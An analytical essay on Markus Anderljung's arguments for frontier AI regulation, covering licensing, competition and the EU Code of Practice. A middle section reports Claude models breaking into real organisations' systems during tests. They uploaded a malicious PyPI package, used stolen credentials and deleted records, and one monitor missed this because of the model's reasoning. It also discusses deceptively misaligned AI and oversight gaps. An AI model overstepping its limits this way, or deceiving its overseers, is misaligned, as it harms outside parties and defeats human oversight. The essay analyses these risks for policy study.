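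Others saw a less abrupt change. IAPS, a think tank, pointed to sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Mythos was roughly on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed. He still thought AI had crossed a threshold where its hacking ability became "quite scary". If he is right, a model can become dangerous without any sudden jump in ability.

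Mythos is mixed evidence for Anderljung's argument. The model arrived early, but he and his co-authors had named its kind of ability three years before. Anthropic found the danger before general release, which supports the paper's call for testing but also shows that a company can catch such a capability without a licensing law.

Widespread harm did not follow immediately either. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated. But Anthropic had restricted the model, so the lack of widespread harm in the first month is weak evidence of what an open release would have done.

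The evidence for proliferation is stronger. Within about five weeks of the announcement, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought such capabilities could be kept in benign hands.

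### When to regulate

Anderljung had doubts about the timing of his own proposal. He told 80,000 Hours that people were only beginning to understand how the models worked, what risks they posed and how to reduce them. Standards written too early might become difficult to change. He worried most that rules based on what was known in 2023 would be inadequate for later risks. In 2023, a regulator could do little more than tell companies to imagine what might be dangerous and test for it as well as they could, which left room for bad tests. A year later, it might be able to name specific tests.

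Anderljung said that if he could put a licensing regime in place that day, he would. But when asked to choose between a guaranteed start that day and one a year later, he answered, "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident." The two answers are compatible, because a government that passes up a chance to regulate may not get another. If the start date is guaranteed, the choice is only between an extra year of protection and an extra year of learning. He did not say how dangerous he expected that year to be.

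The joint paper is more cautious about licensing than Anderljung was on his own. It says that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and it reserves licensing for activities where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm. Anderljung said he felt "pretty confident" that the licensing regime would be good, but that some co-authors were less certain. In 2024 he and Korinek wrote that if AI development slowed, policy could become "more reactive" and respond once more harms had appeared. His case for acting early thus depends partly on how fast AI advances, and progress has since sped up, at least in hacking.

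In October 2023 Anderljung and Korinek discussed the paper on the ChinaTalk podcast, in an episode that the think tank CNAS listed as *Can AI Be Governed?* The host, Jordan Schneider, "came in as a skeptic", according to Lawfare's description.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for waiting to regulate AI in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. But he objects that early rules create path dependency, so later policy has to build on the first attempt even if it was a mistake. A legislature might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is companies with too much power, or set computing thresholds when it should regulate companies. It might also restrict open models and learn too late that they were a useful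 check on corporate power. Ball also thinks that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it privately.

Ball and Anderljung both worry about mistakes that nobody can undo. Anderljung's example is a dangerous model whose weights have spread, and Ball's is a bad institution that has become entrenched. Where a specific capability could kill many people, Anderljung has the better argument, because a legislature can amend a poor testing rule but cannot recall a model once its weights have spread. Ball's argument is stronger against rules that decide which companies may exist. The 2023 paper partly supports his argument, since it lists concentrated power, government abuse and capture by industry among the dangers of its own proposal.

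In practice the two men's views are closer than this suggests. Ball accepts early action on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical solutions exist, and on transparency and whistleblower protection. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because the abilities of new "reasoning models" had impressed him, not because of a disaster. Ball would also rather have regulators supervise companies, as they do banks, than approve each product. Anderljung wanted to license companies too, and mentioned the regulators who sit in on meetings at some large banks as a possible model. They mainly disagree about whether a company should need permission to release each frontier model.

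In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) partly address the worry that standards will become fixed. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and adding more specific rules over time. Such a principle does not go out of date when someone invents a better test, but it is vague, and Anderljung warned in 2023 that vague requirements give companies too much leeway. Schuett and colleagues propose close oversight by regulators and third parties to address this. However, they also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, so the plan depends on governments building up that expertise quickly.

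The chapter is a weaker answer to Ball, because a regulator that enforces principles is still an institution that later governments inherit, and broad principles may give it more discretion than detailed rules would. Schuett, Anderljung and their co-authors treat the decision to regulate as already made, writing that the question is "not whether frontier AI will be regulated, but how".

By early May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models after safety testing, according to Insurance Journal. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Ball calls the resulting policy a "de facto involuntary licensing regime". The US government had reacted to a capability before a catastrophe occurred, which counts against the idea that only rules made in advance can come in time. But it had that chance because Anthropic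 tested the model, held it back and told the public what it had found.

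## Accidents, competition and the likelihood of disaster

Anderljung argues for early rules because of what he expects without them. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that competition would, by default, push companies to release systems they can't reliably control. Some of those systems would be able to carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people, and often nobody would find this out until after release. He expected "all kinds of accidents" in which systems "accidentally use their dangerous capabilities", as well as deliberate misuse.

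In the worst accident Anderljung described on the podcast, a Belgian man killed himself after many conversations with a chatbot that Anderljung said had encouraged him. Anderljung thought the chatbot had played some part in the death, though he said the case was not entirely clear. This kind of accident requires very little AI capability. A similar failure in a system that can break into computer networks could hurt far more people, so the same carelessness becomes more dangerous as models improve.

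### Systems that deceive

Anderljung told 80,000 Hours there was a chance that future systems would be "deceptively misaligned", meaning that they would pursue aims their developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Such a system could pass safety tests without being safe. When Rodriguez asked how much this worried him, he said that anyone testing such a system would be "in a very tough spot". He hoped that companies would learn to train models in ways less likely to produce deception, and that researchers would get better at working out what goes on inside them.

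In a footnote to the joint white paper, Anderljung and his 23 co-authors wrote that AI systems could become extremely difficult to control if they developed both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. They thought it unclear whether models were heading that way, but wrote that "it seems rash to dismiss the possibility". They added, without endorsing the view, that some researchers think deception might be the default result of current training methods. Anderljung was just as tentative when speaking for himself.

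### The break-ins of 2026

Some of Anthropic's models have since caused accidents of roughly the kind Anderljung described. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

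In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. The model then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

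When Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

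This fits Anderljung's forecast in two ways. The models used a dangerous ability in a way that nobody intended, and Anthropic learned of it late. It did not discover one January 2026 incident until August. Its checks before release had also not revealed a problem this severe.

Anderljung had described companies that release a product under competitive pressure and discover the danger afterwards, but these accidents happened during safety testing, which he wanted to make compulsory. He had foreseen this too, telling 80,000 Hours that "the actual experimentation itself might cause harm".

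The incidents are much weaker evidence for deceptive systems. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. However, oversight can fail even if a model is not trying to defeat it. Anthropic also found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

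It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but its first scan flagged possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. In the rest, a model probably had no chance to attack anyone outside.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation is not always an option. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its four incidents, which matters because the September assessment is a company's account of its own products.

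### What competition rewards

Anderljung thought companies would run such risks because competition limits their choices. He thought this was sometimes good. During the Industrial Revolution, he said, a state probably had to educate its people, give women the vote and provide jobs in order to compete. With AI, he feared that the winners might be those who develop systems very fast without quite knowing what the systems will do, and who give them more and more tasks and responsibilities. When Rodriguez asked why AI should be different, Anderljung began his answer with "To some extent we don't know."

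Distrust adds to the competitive pressure. In 2022 Anderljung told Trazzi on *The Inside View* that a developer will be more willing to take a "hit on safety" to get there first if it expects a rival to act irresponsibly or use a powerful system for bad purposes. The rival may reason the same way, so both could cut corners even if both would prefer a slower race.

A government can change this by making the same demands of every company in its jurisdiction. Anderljung described regulation as a "floor on safe behaviour", and thought this helped explain why some AI executives were asking for it. Countries have no higher authority that can do the same for them, and he was especially worried about competition between them.

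The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument. It fits schooling fairly well, since W. E. Forster told Parliament when introducing Britain's Education Act of 1870 that the country's industrial prosperity depended on elementary education. But it fits votes for women badly. New Zealand introduced them in 1893, when it was largely a farming economy, while Switzerland, which had industrialised early, did not allow women to vote in federal elections until 1971. Industrial competition also encouraged child labour and an arms race, and Rodriguez pointed out that some of its results had been bad.

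Anderljung's conclusion can survive these objections because it depends on what competition in AI rewards, not on why women got the vote. Industrial states needed large numbers of workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines do most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to keep the public educated and content. Anderljung did not say this explicitly on the podcast, but it is close to his 2020 worry that a fall in the value of labour would undermine liberal values.

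Competition can also reward safety, since customers avoid products they don't trust. Anderljung accepted this, but guessed that the effect would be too small.

Events in 2026 gave his argument some support. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. One would expect people caught in a race to say this, but it is also a convenient belief for executives.

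*Who Can Say No?* itself gives a reason to doubt them. It finds that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms of control it examines began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the others. It mainly argues that people hand control to AI one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. Anderljung also worried about handing over responsibilities, but he blamed competitive pressure, whereas *Who Can Say No?* proposes making a named person responsible for every consequential decision.

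### Automating AI research

AI research is among the most important work that companies could hand over to AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for tracking how far companies have automated this research and what the effects have been. Anderljung is the senior author among five, so the paper is better evidence of his views than a document with two dozen signatories, though three of his co-authors share first authorship.

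The paper's central concept is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 changes to its code each day, and staff can properly check 400. If the agents speed up to 3,000 changes a day and staff can still check only 400, the number of unchecked changes rises from 600 to 2,600, even if no single change is riskier than before. Human researchers might also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and missed errors could lead to a loss of control. If companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people might decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

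Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents that take over routine work could also give researchers more time for checking. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be stronger, so they want data, including a count of what they call "AI subversion incidents". They warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

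In 2023 Anderljung talked mostly about models that reach the public or that thieves might steal, whereas the 2026 paper is mostly about what happens inside a company while it is still building a model. The paper recommends measurements rather than the licences he had earlier asked for, but this isn't a sign that he has given up on licensing, because the paper's subject is measurement.

In 2023 Anderljung already guessed that developers would eventually have to automate much of the work of making AI safe, and that AI systems would have to police one another. He compared this to the US tax authority, whose staff understand the tax code less well than the banks' lawyers but still do "an OK job" of reining them in. The 2026 paper puts more emphasis on how this arrangement could fail.

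Others have put the danger more strongly. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those who signed a 2026 statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Jack Clark reproduced the statement on his website.

### The EU Code of Practice

Loss of control also appears in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements for general-purpose AI apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure suggested in the 2023 white paper. These requirements took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the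 Code of Practice* (2025).

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung as one of two vice-chairs of Working Group 4, which covered governance, meaning how companies organise their handling of risk. A different group covered risk assessment, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. They closely match the dangerous capabilities listed in 2023:

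| Capability in the 2023 white paper | Systemic risk in the Code |
|---|---|
| Letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Producing and spreading persuasive, personalised disinformation | Harmful manipulation |
| Carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Evading human control through deception and concealment | Loss of control |

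The last pair differs more than the others. The 2023 paper describes a system that escapes control by deceiving people. The Code's category covers any model that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down, whether or not it deceives anyone. Neither list includes competition, which Anderljung stressed when speaking for himself. That may be because both lists are meant for developers, and no developer can resolve the competition between them alone.

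The Code is weak evidence of what Anderljung believes, because thirteen experts led the drafting and his group was not responsible for risk assessment. But it does show that a concern he had helped to publicise became part of European regulation within two years. Other governments are divided. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

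### How likely he thinks disaster is

Anderljung has said much more about how AI could go wrong than about how likely that is. He told 80,000 Hours that the effects of AI were likely to be, "at the very least, not optimal by default". He added that development driven by competition would be "far from optimal", and that competition between countries "could be really quite bad".

These phrases could describe anything from mass unemployment to human extinction, since both would be far from optimal. "At the very least" sets a minimum, but he did not say how much worse he expected things to be. He was also describing what would happen without intervention, and he was "pretty sure" that people could put society on a better track. He felt positive about the previous six months of AI policy.

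He gave no probability of catastrophe and no date for human-level AI in that interview, and the joint papers of 2023 and 2026 contain neither. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, but make no forecast of their own. When Rodriguez said that many people agree AI poses "real existential threats" and asked whether a policy agenda was ready, Anderljung answered the policy question without accepting or disputing the premise.

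Public statements don't show how likely Anderljung thinks a catastrophe is. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, two of Anderljung's co-authors on the white paper, are among the statement's leading signatories. Anderljung is not one of the fifty or so people the Center lists first, but he may be among the hundreds of others who signed. A signature would not reveal a probability, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to guard against it. The 2026 statement on automated research came from people who work at AI companies, so the absence of his name there would not be evidence of his views.

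Anderljung and his co-authors defended regulation without giving a numerical estimate of the risk. They thought it "prudent" to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, because existing models were already very capable and the first dangerous one would be hard to predict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of a loss of control, but likewise argues that the remaining uncertainty warrants sustained attention.

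This reasoning works better for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Even a small chance of disaster can justify more research or better reporting, but licensing also delays useful products. If a licensing regime cost society $10 billion a year and halved the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage, its benefits would exceed its costs only if the chance without it was above 0.2%. Anderljung's confidence in licensing suggests that he thought the benefits would exceed the costs, but he could have had in mind either a small chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a lesser one.
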